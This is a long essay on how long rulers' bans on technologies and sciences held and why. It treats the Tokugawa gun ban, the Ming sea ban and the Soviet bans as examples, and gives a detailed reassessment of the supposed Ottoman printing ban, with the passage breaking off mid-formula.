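# How long rulers' bans on sciences and technologies held, and why

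## What a ruler's ban is, and how to tell how long it held

Governments and churches have sometimes forbidden their people a technology or a field of study. The best-known cases are firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, private voyages in Ming China, printing in the Ottoman Empire, genetics and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) in the Soviet Union, and the books on the Index, the Catholic Church's lists of forbidden reading. Historians disagree about most of these cases, including whether some of the bans existed at all.

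Writers on technology policy cite the same few cases as evidence on whether an authority can stop people from doing something they know how to do, or could learn to do, and for how long. Most of these writers have governments in mind, but some now ask the same question about an AI system powerful enough to police what humans study and build.

*The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay that searched the last thousand years for large-scale prohibitions of technology and found about 40, counts any official injunction against a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation. That definition includes a community that gives something up by common consent. An imposed ban is a narrower category, in which a ruler places a prohibition on people who did not choose it. The limits on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) were chosen. In the *Summary Statement of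 the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in 1975, the biologists who could do the experiments put off the most dangerous ones and urged colleagues to follow the document until national codes existed. Even so, the commercial race to clone insulin soon led to a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, as Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. An imposed ban starts without the kind of consent the biologists gave, so it depends far more on enforcement.

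### Legal life and effective life

*The Futility of Prohibition* says the Japanese gun ban lasted a century, while other writers say it lasted 250 years. The figures differ partly because the facts are disputed and partly because they measure different things.

A ban's legal life is the number of years from its decree to its repeal. Its effective life is the number of years in which the banned activity was rare where the ban applied. Historians can work out the legal life from the statutes, if those survive. To work out the effective life, they need evidence of what people did, such as workshop accounts, customs records, private letters or the possessions people left in their houses when they died.

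A ban's legal life can be much longer than its effective life, as an invented case shows. Suppose a king forbids his subjects to make mechanical clocks. Before the decree, the kingdom's workshops make 300 clocks a year. The king's officers shut the workshops, seize the tools and hang a man who reopens his, and for twenty years the kingdom makes fewer than ten clocks a year. Then the king's son wants clocks for his observatory and licenses a workshop in the palace. Some of its apprentices slip away to the cities and sell clocks on their own account. More clocks come by sea from a republic where people never stopped making them. The kingdom's workshops make 40 clocks in the twenty-first year and 150 in the twenty-sixth, and soon the magistrates own clocks themselves and stop bringing cases. The decree remains law until a commission clearing out old statutes repeals it in its two-hundredth year,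 so the ban has a legal life of 200 years and an effective life of 20.

The figure of 20 depends on what "rare" means. If it means less than a tenth of the old output, the effective life ends after year 20. If it means less than half, the effective life runs to year 25. Quarrels of this kind shift the answer by a few years, while the choice between legal and effective life shifts it by nearly two centuries. (Real cases seldom come with production figures, and "rare" then becomes a matter of judgement.)

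A ruler's reach is the territory and people the ruler can actually police. In the story, the king's reach certainly includes the three cities, but not the republic, and perhaps not the mountain villages of his own kingdom. An exemption is the ruler's permission for some people to keep using what is banned, as the palace workshop does. A leak is banned activity that continues within the ruler's reach, such as runaway apprentices selling clocks in the cities. An outside source is a place beyond the ruler's reach, such as the republic, where the banned activity goes on and from which it can return.

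Deterrence, which means that people never start the banned work because they expect punishment or no career, is harder to see. A boy who is good with gears becomes a locksmith, and no court or customs house has a reason to record his name. A short list of trials is therefore hard to interpret, since it may mean that everyone was too frightened to try or that officials had given up enforcing the ban.

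In Japan, for example, the shoguns' sumptuary edicts limited the luxuries that each class could enjoy. According to Viewing Japanese Prints, a reference site on woodblock prints, the legal documents and popular literature of the period record only a few arrests for breaking them. This could mean that people obeyed the edicts or that officials rarely enforced them. Weak enforcement is more likely, because new edicts kept referring to old ones and townspeople called such rules *mikka hatto*, "three-day laws". The repetition alone wouldn't prove it, since a government may renew old laws out of routine.

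A ban's effect can also outlast the ban itself. If the king had enforced his decree for forty years and then repealed it, the last master clockmaker might already have died, and clocks would have stayed rare until someone relearned the craft or brought it from the republic.

Collections of many bans can also mislead. *The Futility of Prohibition* separates how long a ban stands from whether it works during that time, which it calls "a much harder question to answer". Its durations are therefore closer to how long bans stayed in law. It plots them against the year each ban began and finds that they have shortened as technology has sped up. However, the chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban from 1700 could be included whether it lasted five years or 250, but one from 1980 could be included only if it ended within a few decades. The plotted durations would therefore fall towards the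 present even if rulers had become no worse at enforcement.

### What enforcement requires

A ruler can have unlimited authority to ban clockmaking and still be unable to find the clockmakers. The sociologist Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of power that explain why. Despotic power is what a ruling elite may do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the whole realm. The Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power, since in principle he could do as he liked with anybody in his domain, but he had much less infrastructural power. Mann compares such rulers to the Red Queen, who can have any head cut off "provided the person is at hand". Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power but much more infrastructural power. They cannot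 kill opponents at will, but they can tax incomes at source without asking the taxpayer's kin or neighbours, which on Mann's account no state before about 1850 could do.

A ruler needs only despotic power to issue a decree and leave it unrepealed for two centuries. A ban's reach depends on infrastructural power, and its effective life depends largely on its reach. Mann traces the growth of infrastructural power to developments such as divided and coordinated administration, literacy, standard coins and weights, and faster transport and messages. He adds that none of these belongs to the state alone. Smugglers can use the same roads as inspectors, and people who can read the ruler's notices can also read a forbidden book. A better-equipped state therefore does not automatically gain an advantage over its subjects.

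Rulers had a fairly small set of tools for closing the distance.

| Tool | What the ruler does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Permits named people or workshops and forbids everyone else | Equipment or premises too large to hide, and a permit valuable enough that its holders will report unlicensed rivals |
| Registers | Lists the people, households or objects that matter | Literate officials in every district who keep the lists up to date |
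| Confiscation | Seizes the things themselves | Objects that are hard to hide and hard to make again, and enough men to search for them |
| Dismissal | Removes people from the posts in which they do the work | Control over nearly all the jobs, and work that nobody can do without one |
| Border control | Searches ships, travellers and cargoes | Few points of entry, and inspectors who recognise what they are looking for and refuse bribes |
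| Informers | Rewards or frightens people into reporting others | Activity that neighbours or colleagues can see, and courts able to sort true reports from malicious ones |
| Collective punishment | Punishes a whole group for the act of one member | Groups whose members can watch one another, and a ruler willing to hurt innocent and useful people |

Several of these let a government with few officials rely on its subjects to watch one another. In Tokugawa Japan, groups of five households answered for one another's conduct, and every family had to register with a Buddhist temple, a rule meant in part to expose hidden Christians. Such arrangements work better against activities that make noise or smoke, or leave something bulky outdoors, than against reading alone at night. Confiscation has a similar limit, because an officer can take away a telescope but not the knowledge of how to grind a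 lens. To suppress a field of study, a ruler therefore has to rely heavily on dismissal and deterrence, and dismissal works only where scholars need an employer whom the ruler controls.

### The five powers

The rulers in the best-known cases differed greatly in what they could do.

- The Tokugawa shogunate was the hereditary military government that ruled Japan from Edo, now Tokyo, between 1603 and 1868, above some 300 regional lords called daimyo. It kept the lords' wives and children in Edo but, as the University of Colorado's *Imaging Japanese History* explains, mostly left the lords to issue their own law codes and run their own courts.
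- The Ming court governed China from 1368 to 1644 through an emperor and the officials he posted to the provinces. Its sea ban (*haijin*), a prohibition on private overseas trade and travel, bore hardest on coastal people such as those of Fujian, whose salty land gave poor harvests and who lived by their boats.
- The Ottoman sultans ruled from Istanbul after 1453, and at its height their empire covered south-eastern Europe, Anatolia, much of the Middle East and most of the North African coast. They issued decrees alongside Islamic law and let Christian and Jewish communities manage many of their own affairs.
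- The papacy claimed authority over what every Catholic read, and exercised it through two bodies in Rome: the Inquisition, which Pope Paul III founded in 1542 to pursue heresy, and the Congregation of the Index, which from 1571 kept the list of forbidden books that the Church finally abolished in 1966. As a government it ruled only the Papal States in central Italy, so elsewhere it needed bishops and Catholic princes to act for it.
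- The Soviet party-state, which lasted from 1922 to 1991, placed the ministries, universities, scientific academies, journals and police under the control of one party. Mann puts it near the type of state that is strong in both kinds of power, though he suspects that it gave up some infrastructural grip for the sake of despotic freedom.

Only the Soviet state had anything like a modern government's ability to reach individuals throughout its territory. It was also the only employer available to most scientists.

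### Four questions for every case

Few people may do something for many years whether the ban on it is strong, weak or nonexistent. Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

**Was there an order?** A good answer gives the order's text or a reliable copy, its date, the people it bound and the penalty. Without those, a "ban" may be a traveller's story that later historians repeated, or a real order that covered far less than they supposed. People may also obey a ban that was never issued, so a ban can have an effective life without a legal one. English investors reportedly avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

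**Did people want what was banned?** *The Futility of Prohibition* observes that some technologies fade only because few people adopt them. If demand was low, rarity is poor evidence that enforcement worked. Signs of demand include smuggling, high illicit prices, petitions for permission, and a rush into the activity after repeal. It also helps to compare similar people just outside the ruler's control, although they may have had different needs or more money.

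**Could the ruler reach everyone able to do it?** This depends on how many such people there were, where they lived and who governed them. In 1650 the shogun directly controlled land assessed at 4.2 million *koku* of rice (one *koku* was roughly a year's food for one person), out of 26 million for the whole country. In the rest he worked largely through lords, and had to trust them to enforce his wishes or frighten them into doing so. A ban is also easier to enforce on a craft with sixty masters than on a book that any literate person can copy. And however tight the ruler's hold at home, if the skill survives elsewhere, a single ship or returning student can bring it back.

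**Did the ruler need what he banned?** A ruler's need for what he bans can shorten the ban's effective life or prolong it. A ruler who needs guns, ships or physicists will grant exemptions, which keep tools and trained people in the country, where people without permission can easily reach them. Exemptions also give officials a reason to ignore violations. But an exemption can prolong a ban too, because a ruler whose own workshop supplies all the clocks he wants has no reason to let anyone else make them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many exempt people he needs and how closely he can watch them. Need can also arise decades into a ban, when a neighbour arms or a harvest fails, so a ban that did the ruler no harm at first may harm him later.

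## Three views of what the bans show

Writers draw three different conclusions from the famous bans. Some hold that a ban only delays what it forbids (the postponement view). Others think a ban can last for centuries if one ruler controls a whole region, because nobody nearby keeps the activity going (the single-ruler view). Some historians doubt the cases themselves, because they find no ban, a much narrower ban than the one in the story, or few people who wanted the science or technology (the revisionist view).

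### Bans as postponements

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans only postpone technologies. He says people adopt new technologies by default, so a society that wants to stop one must deliberately refuse it. He found only about 40 cases of this in 1,000 years, which he takes as a sign of how hard it is. Even these bans, he says, lasted little longer than it took an accepted technology to become obsolete. The long bans he names were on guns in Japan (a century), exploration ships in Ming China (three centuries) and silk reeling in Italy (two centuries). All three come from a time when technologies took centuries to change.

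Kelly thinks bans don't last because they are local. A technology forbidden in one country continues to thrive in another and eventually returns. He thinks the delay can still have value. The Amish find it useful, and other people hope that a better technology will appear in the meantime. A ban that protects a livelihood, such as the French one on machine-made cotton cloth, can also work for a while, though it often makes the eventual change more painful. But he thinks a ban cannot permanently get rid of something that the authorities find subversive or immoral. The Index and the Soviet ban on genetics were roughly of this kind.

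The word "postponement" fits almost any ban, including one that ended after three years, one that ended after 300, and one still in force that may yet end. But a delay of 250 years would matter a great deal to the ten generations who lived through it. The postponement view can be wrong, and therefore interesting, only if it includes a claim about how long the delays last. Kelly does claim that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up.

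### Whether bans have become shorter

Kelly's evidence that bans have become shorter is a chart that leaves out bans still in force, and the resulting distortion is easy to work out. The chart's image file on *The Futility of Prohibition* is named 200602011748, which looks like a time stamp for 1 February 2006, so 2006 is a reasonable date for the count.

Suppose that every ban, in whatever century it began, has the same chance of about one in a hundred of ending in any given year. Bans then last 100 years on average (statisticians call such lengths exponentially distributed), and rulers get neither better nor worse at enforcing them. Now suppose that someone makes a list in 2006 and includes only the bans that have ended. For bans that began T years earlier, the ones on the list will have lasted on average

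100 − T / (e^(T/100) − 1) years.

| Year the bans began | Years until 2006 (T) | Share that had ended | Average length of those that had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 506 | 99% | 97 years |
| 1700 | 306 | 95% | 85 years |
| 1900 | 106 | 65% | 44 years |
| 1980 | 26 | 23% | 12 years |

The average falls from 97 years to 12, although nothing about the bans has changed.

Counting the unfinished bans removes the distortion. Of 100 bans that began in 1980, about 23 would have ended by 2006, after about 12 years on average, and the other 77 would still have been in force after 26 years. The 100 bans would have lasted nearly 2,300 years in total by then. Dividing that by the 23 endings gives about 100 years per ending, which is the true average. Kelly could have made the same calculation with his own cases if he had listed the bans still in force.

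His list probably has another bias in the same direction. The old bans that historians know about are likely to be the longer ones, because a prince's two-year ban from 1350 may have left no trace, while newspapers would have reported one from 1950.

Bans may still have become shorter, but the chart is poor evidence for it. Some of the bans it had to leave out have lasted well. The current bans listed by thecis.ca (2025) include the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and many countries' laws against human reproductive cloning. The treaty was voluntary for governments, but not for all the manufacturers in those countries. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* directly challenges the postponement view, arguing that bans or crushing regulation can halt one industry while the rest of society moves on. Its example is American nuclear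 power, where it says no new plant appeared between 1978 and 2023, although plants already under way did open in those years. That is a long time for a modern technology, but nuclear power was never banned, and high costs may have contributed as much as regulation.

### Who asks for a ban

Kelly's essay has little on who wants bans, a question the economic historian Joel Mokyr has studied for decades. Mokyr shared the 2025 economics prize with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), all three show how innovation creates conflicts, and how established companies and interest groups will block it if nobody manages those conflicts.

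Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, treats resistance as mostly rational. Nearly every new technique leaves somebody worse off, and a market gives that person no way to vote against it. A weaver who hates power looms can refuse to buy the cloth they make, but he can't stop his neighbours from buying it. So he has a reason to move the decision out of the market and into some place where he has more influence. Mokyr writes a society's way of deciding as

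G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

Here G_M is the market's decision, G_V is the result of a vote, and G_D is the decision of some smaller body, which may be a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a violent mob or a dictator. The weights α and β are the shares of decisions that go to the market and to the smaller body. Losers therefore fight first over the weights and then over the decision itself. They can get an imposed ban when β is close to 1 and the smaller body is a single ruler, since they then have only one person to persuade.

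Some people who lose from a new technology resist it more than others. Owners of machines resist less than one might expect, because they can buy the new machines too. Lancashire mill owners, for example, moved into steam even though they had valuable sites for water power. Skilled workers have more reason to resist, because a middle-aged craftsman cannot exchange his skills for new ones. Many of Europe's craft guilds came to protect such skills by fixing prices, prescribing methods and limiting who could enter the trade.

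The guilds still depended on rulers, who did not always back them. In the 1560s three Parisian coppersmiths invented a better helmet. The armourers, who held the exclusive right to defensive weapons, stopped the coppersmiths from making it until King Charles IX overruled them. In 1855 Vienna's cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way of making furniture from bent wood, because he wasn't a registered cabinetmaker. Their suit failed when the court made his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory". Bans that protect a trade seem to last only while the ruler values the trade more than the product.

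Sometimes the ruler himself stands to lose from a new technology. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, retells a Roman story about an inventor who offered unbreakable glass to the emperor Tiberius. After making sure that nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius had the man killed to protect his own glassworks. True or not, the story describes the ideal case for a ban, because one man held the only copy of the knowledge. Mokyr's 1997 paper also accepts the traditional account of Japan, in which the government got rid of muskets to keep its monopoly on violence. If he is right about the motive, the government was a more reliable backer of the gun ban than any guild would have been. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* also counts among the opponents of new technology intellectuals who object on principle rather than to protect an interest.

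Mokyr's work only partly supports the postponement view. He says that new knowledge is hard to eradicate once enough people have it, because it survives as long as one person who holds it does, and because people can write much of it down. But he thinks stasis or very slow change has been the rule and the modern West the exception, whereas Kelly thinks adoption is the default. If Mokyr is right, the small number of large bans is weak evidence that bans are difficult, because guilds, custom and religious teaching may have held back new techniques so well that rulers seldom needed to forbid them.

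### One ruler over a whole region

The single-ruler view comes from an old argument about why Europe, rather than China, went through an industrial revolution. Mokyr traces it to the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume wrote in 1742 that division into small neighbouring states favours learning because it checks both power and authority. Koyama, in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, lists more than fifteen works on the theme since 1925.

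In *How to Get Rich*, a talk he gave in New York in 1999, the geographer Jared Diamond argued that no single person could abolish a technology throughout Renaissance Europe, because it was divided into about 2,000 principalities. By Diamond's account, various courts refused Columbus six times before the king and queen of Spain changed their minds. When a Chinese emperor turned against the great ocean fleets of the early fifteenth century, his order applied to the whole country, and China lost its tradition of building such ships. Diamond attributes the difference to geography. Mountains and peninsulas divided Europe, while China's two great rivers run parallel and were easy to join by canal.

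Suppose each court would reject a new idea nine times out of ten. In a region with one court, the idea would have a 10% chance of being accepted. With seven courts, the chance that at least one would accept it rises to 52%, and with fifty it is over 99%. These figures hold only if the courts decide independently. If all fifty follow the advice of one church, they count as a single court, and the chance is back to 10%.

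It also assumes that people with ideas can get from one court to the next. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, therefore pairs political division with the "republic of letters", in which scholars across Europe corresponded and read each other's work. His 2005 paper gives movement as the main mechanism, since no single ruler could control original thinkers when they could leave.

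In his talk, Diamond explains why bans fail in a divided region. He says that a European prince who banned firearms soon found that the prince next door had kept them. Either the neighbour conquered him, or he realised his mistake and got guns from next door. So a ban can fail because the ruler comes to need what he banned, or because an outside source can supply it. Diamond thinks Japan's ban lasted because Japan had no neighbours who threatened it and none from whom it could get guns back. On his account, a long ban requires isolation as well as unity. He also gives the example of about 4,000 Tasmanians who, cut off from the Australian mainland for 10,000 years, stopped making the bone tools their ancestors had brought with them. If small isolated groups can lose a skill without any ban, an isolated ruler may need less enforcement than other rulers do.

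The historian Walter Scheidel makes the broadest version of the argument in *Escape from Rome* (2020). No empire on the scale of Rome ever returned to Europe, and he believes that fifteen centuries of competition gave people room to innovate that large empires elsewhere denied them. He told Stanford News (2019) that when central control ended, rival political, military, economic and religious groups began to fight, bargain and compromise. So a dissenter could look for protection within his own country as well as across the border.

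The argument has well-known problems as an explanation of Europe's wealth. Diamond himself points out that India was even more divided than Europe but less innovative, and concludes that some intermediate amount of division is best. A reviewer of Scheidel's book, writing in Reason, asks why the breakthrough took so long if competing powers were the key. China was also divided at times, once for more than three centuries. Mokyr now gives more weight to other causes. The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't* uses one word, "culture", to sum up his recent book with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini.

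Those objections do less damage to the narrower claim about bans, because political division could let forbidden work survive somewhere even if it explains the Industrial Revolution poorly. Two other difficulties matter more here. First, Columbus was asking for ships and money. The courts that turned him down did not forbid him to sail, and he needed only one patron to say yes. Someone who faces a ban needs a safe place to work, and his own country gets the work back only if it can cross the border again. Second, an order can apply to all of China without everyone there obeying it. In Mann's terms, Diamond gives the emperor despotic power over a whole region and assumes, without saying so, that he has infrastructural power too.

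Mokyr's judgement falls somewhere between the postponement and single-ruler views. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), he writes that no barrier against foreign culture was ever wholly effective, though Tokugawa Japan's came close and North Korea is making a serious effort.

### Doubts about the famous cases

The revisionist view has no single spokesman, because most of its holders specialise in one country. They suspect that policy writers learned much of what they know about the famous bans from one another. Juma (2016), for example, reports that the Ottoman Empire forbade the printing of the Koran for nearly 400 years, and that Sultan Selim I "is said to have decreed" in 1515 that printing was punishable by death. The first claim concerns one book and the second is reported as hearsay, but a reader could easily conclude that the empire had banned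 the printing press for four centuries. The historian Kathryn Schwartz has questioned whether the sultans banned printing at all. Specialists on Japan have likewise criticised Noel Perrin, whose book *Giving Up the Gun* made the story of the abandoned firearms famous.

Diamond's own account gives reason to doubt that the end of the Ming fleets was the result of a ban. He says that the emperor thought the ships a waste of money. An emperor who stops paying for his own fleet is cutting his budget, which doesn't forbid his subjects anything. The sea ban did bind them, but it was a separate measure. Kelly seems to confuse the two when he writes that Ming China outlawed "exploration sailing ships" for three centuries.

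This matters for both of the other views, because they rely on the same traditional stories. Japan and China are two of the three long bans that Kelly names. If historians rejected these two, the early part of his chart would lose some of its longest durations, and he would have less shortening to explain. His more general claim that bans rarely hold would be stronger, since it would have fewer exceptions. Diamond's argument would lose more support, because the guns and the fleets are his main evidence that one ruler, or one ruling class, can make a technology disappear.

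The revisionists' arguments also have weaknesses. A decree may be missing because the archive that held it burned. Doubts about the Ottoman ban do not weaken the case for the Soviet one, which is documented. The argument from low demand needs particular care because a ban can itself reduce demand. People who have never fired a gun or owned a printed book may not petition for either, and after fifty years officials could mistake their silence for indifference. Evidence of demand from before the ban is therefore more reliable.

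### Facts that would favour each view

| View | Facts in its favour | Facts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Leaks appear within a few years, and the activity soon returns from an outside source or through the ruler's own exemptions | A well-documented ban keeps something that people wanted rare for several generations |
| Single ruler | An order binds the whole region and officials enforce it, people clearly want what it forbids, and it fails only when outsiders arrive or the ruler loses control | Long bans succeed in divided regions, or isolated rulers with no rivals fail quickly |
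| Revisionist | Nobody has a reliable text of the order, the earliest reports are late or foreign, or the activity was just as rare among similar people under no ban | Dated orders survive, along with records of punishment and a rush into the activity after repeal |

One case can support more than one view. An order might have been much narrower than people later believed and still have held for a century over the few people it bound. Evidence from one empire can also support different views if officials enforced the ban in the capital and ignored it on the coast.

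A slow recovery after a repeal is especially hard to interpret. If nobody opens a printing shop for twenty years, the ban may have been irrelevant, or the trade may have died out under it. Imports help distinguish these explanations, because people who want books but have no printers usually buy foreign ones.

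## Printing in the Ottoman Empire, and whether it was banned

In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, some thirty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. His son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death, and it lasted until Ahmed III licensed a press in 1727. Most versions limit the ban to the Arabic script, which Ottoman Muslims used for both Turkish and Arabic. Such a ban would have been law for 242 years. Since the sultans ruled most of the eastern Mediterranean for much of that time, it would be one of the best cases for the single-ruler view. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon names more than a dozen works that accepted the traditional explanation at least in part, including an earlier book of his own.

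### Where the story came from

Historians had written of four Ottoman decrees on printing. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, looked for the decrees themselves and found evidence for only two, from 1588 and 1727, both of which helped people who dealt in printed books. According to Blair (2023), in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, the search began when Schwartz, then Blair's student, came across a casual reference to the ban of 1485 while reading for an exam. She had read many Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one mentioned.

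The earliest mention Schwartz could find of the decrees by Bayezid and Selim is in a French book of 1584 by the friar André Thevet. Pearse (2009) gives the passage in English in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post he later updated with Schwartz's findings. Thevet wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, by an ordinance of 1483, and that Selim had confirmed it in 1515. This first known report came a century after the supposed ordinance. It gives a different year from the modern story, and it describes a ban on using printed books rather than on making them. An Edinburgh magazine still gave Thevet's version in 1848.

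Thevet was a poor witness. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, as Blair notes, and when he published an account of his voyage to the New World, the man who had actually written it sued him. In the passage about the ban, Thevet also wrote that Armenians, among others, produced their books only by hand, but Armenians had opened a press in Istanbul in 1567.

Four years after Thevet's book came out, Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, thinks the decree was meant to stop the Ottoman authorities from interfering with the merchants. People had been breaking open their shipments and taking the books for little or no money, and Murad told them to pay the proper price. He would hardly have protected this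 trade if his subjects faced death for using printed books. But the decree doesn't show that Muslims were free to print them.

Other Europeans who knew the empire gave different reasons for the lack of Turkish printing. Ogier de Busbecq, a Habsburg ambassador, wrote in 1560 that nobody had yet persuaded the Turks to print, because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. Nicolas de Nicolay, whose travel book appeared in English in 1585, reported that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal printed in several languages but had no permission to print in Turkish or Arabic. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had fought the Ottomans, been their prisoner of war and knew their language, denied that there was a ban, though he knew that most people believed in one. He thought the Turks wanted to protect their copyists' living, and said they had told this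 to Christians and Jews who hoped to set up presses for profit.

Marsigli provides the best evidence that there was no decree, but he also reports that Ottomans turned would-be printers away. Pearse concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever its legal form. The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because Marsigli gives no names or dates in the passage and doesn't say whether the people who refused were officials. Still, a government can prevent printing without a decree by turning down every applicant, and a few refusals may be enough to deter everyone else from applying.

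Writers kept repeating the story of the decree after Marsigli denied it. In the late eighteenth century an official of the French royal library repeated the date of 1515 and cited manuscript notes that historians cannot identify. Schwartz suspected that the real source was again Thevet. In the nineteenth century Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, the first Ottoman to write a history of the empire's printing, claimed that Ottomans had valued the technology as soon as they encountered it. But he blamed a religious faction for slowing its spread, and he and other historians used the episode to argue that a modern state must limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century the historian Bernard Lewis, whose work also circulated in Arabic, lent his authority to the story of the ban.

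Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* quotes Schwartz's abstract, which traces the claim of a ban to Europeans who wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. The case against the decrees rests on the decrees' missing texts and on Thevet's weakness as a source, since the Europeans' motive doesn't make the claim false.

The missing texts are weaker evidence against the ban than they seem. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) recounts that when a writer referred to the edict in an Ottoman historical journal in 1911, a critic replied that the state archives held no edicts from before 1553. The writer therefore couldn't have seen the edict there, but its absence from the archives doesn't show that it never existed. Even a genuine decree might not have lasted, however. Pearse points out that a sultan's decree held only for his own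 reign. If so, Selim's order lapsed when he died in 1520. The story includes no later renewal, so the ban would have been legally in force for at most 35 years.

### Presses, permits and imported books

People printed in the empire long before 1727. Jewish exiles from Spain had a Hebrew press in Istanbul by the mid-1490s, and Jews later printed in Salonika, Edirne, Izmir and Safed. The Armenian press opened in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. In 1706 the deacon Abdallah Zakhir began printing with Arabic type in Aleppo under the direction of a Christian patriarch, and by Ayalon's count he produced eight religious works before the press closed five years later. All these places were within the sultan's reach, so he had no general ban on printing. If he banned Arabic type, either the Christians of Aleppo were exempt or their press operated despite the ban.

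*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?*, an article from December 2025, presents an even earlier example. It describes receipts for the poll tax on non-Muslims, printed in Arabic script from carved blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them after it reformed the tax in 1691, or they may be forgeries. If the government ordered them, it was using a technology that it had supposedly outlawed.

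Ibrahim Müteferrika founded the first press for Muslim readers. He was a Hungarian from Transylvania who had converted to Islam and served the court as a diplomat. *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)* (Sabev, 2019) shows that he was printing well before he had a permit. He made a map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719 and one of the Black Sea a few years later. In his application to the grand vizier, probably from 1726, he wrote that he had been trying to print for eight years with the help of Jona, a Jewish printer in Istanbul. He enclosed sample pages of an Arabic–Turkish dictionary and asked for state money as well as permission. He would hardly have put all this in writing if he had thought printing was punishable by death.

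The grand vizier approved, and the chief mufti, the empire's highest religious official, issued a favourable legal opinion. Ahmed III signed the decree in July 1727. In it he recalled the books that Muslims had lost to the Mongols and in the Christian conquest of Spain, praised printing as a way to produce thousands of accurate copies, and appointed three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to oversee proofreading. The decree contains no reference to an earlier ban.

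The decree excludes books on Islamic law, commentary on the Koran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. It says that Müteferrika's own request had left out these subjects, perhaps because he expected a refusal. Coşgel and colleagues date the end of the exclusion to 1802, which means it was in legal force for 75 years. Unlike the supposed bans of 1485 and 1515, this restriction has a surviving text.

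### What Müteferrika printed and sold

The press issued sixteen editions between 1729 and 1742, and Müteferrika died early in 1747. In 2002 Sabev came across the inventory of Müteferrika's estate in an Istanbul archive. He could estimate how well each title had sold by subtracting the unsold copies listed in the inventory from the print run.

| Books | Printed in | Copies printed | Unsold in 1747 |
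|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Turkish dictionary | 1729 | 500 | 1 |
| Five books, on voyages, the fall of the Safavid shahs, the Americas, Tamerlane and Egypt | 1729–30 | 3,700 | 1,114 |
| History of the caliphs | 1730 | 500 | 235 |
| Turkish grammar for French speakers | 1730 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Three short books, on government, magnetism and the wars in Bosnia | 1732–41 | 1,500 (partly assumed) | 240 |
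| Katib Çelebi's world geography | 1732 | 500 | 249 |
| Katib Çelebi's calendar of histories | 1733 | 500 | 226 |
| Naima's history | 1734 | 500 | 112 |
| Raşid's history | 1741 | 500 (assumed) | 306 |

The table leaves out the last book, a Persian–Turkish dictionary of 1742. Sabev assumed print runs of 500 for two titles whose actual runs are unknown. On that assumption, the press printed about 9,200 copies of the books in the table and had sold or otherwise disposed of about 6,600 of them (72%) by 1747, or about 370 a year.

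This was a decent result for a new business, but few people followed Müteferrika's example. Historians' counts of the Turkish books printed in Istanbul up to 1800 range from Ayalon's 24 to the 33 that Coşgel and colleagues give. By comparison, according to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, a single Jewish press published 188 books between 1710 and 1778. (Jewish printers may have had readers abroad as well, since Istanbul was a centre of Hebrew printing alongside Venice and Amsterdam.)

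If a ban had been holding back strong demand, many printers should have started work after 1727. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the decree was not a real test of demand, because it gave Müteferrika and his partner exclusive rights and barred them from printing the religious books that people wanted most. The monopoly is a fair objection, but by their own figures the religious exclusion seems to have mattered less. In the decade after 1831, long after the exclusion had ended, Ottoman presses published 278 books, and only 22% were religious. Most of the books were on subjects that the 1727 decree had already allowed.

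Printing could stop without a ban, as Hebrew printing in Istanbul apparently did. Istanbul Tarihi reports that nobody published Hebrew books in the city between 1683 and 1710, although its Jewish community had nearly two centuries of printing experience. It attributes the gap to the movement around Sabbatai Zevi, a rabbi whom many Jews had taken for the messiah.

### Printing and the sultan's legitimacy

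Coşgel and colleagues admit that the edict of 1485 is poorly attested, but they still think that the sultans restricted Arabic type. In their explanation, a ruler can collect more tax, at less cost, when his subjects believe in his right to rule, and Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars to sustain that belief. The scholars named the sultan in the Friday sermon and ruled on which taxes were lawful. In the sixteenth century the chief mufti Ebussuud held that a tithe need not be a tenth and could be as much as half the crop.

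The scholars owed their authority partly to the way they taught. A student read a text aloud to his teacher, who licensed him to pass it on once he showed that he understood it. With printed books, people could have learned without such a teacher. The scholars would have lost influence, and their support would have been less useful to the sultan.

The paper puts this into a formula for the ruler's revenue:

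R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

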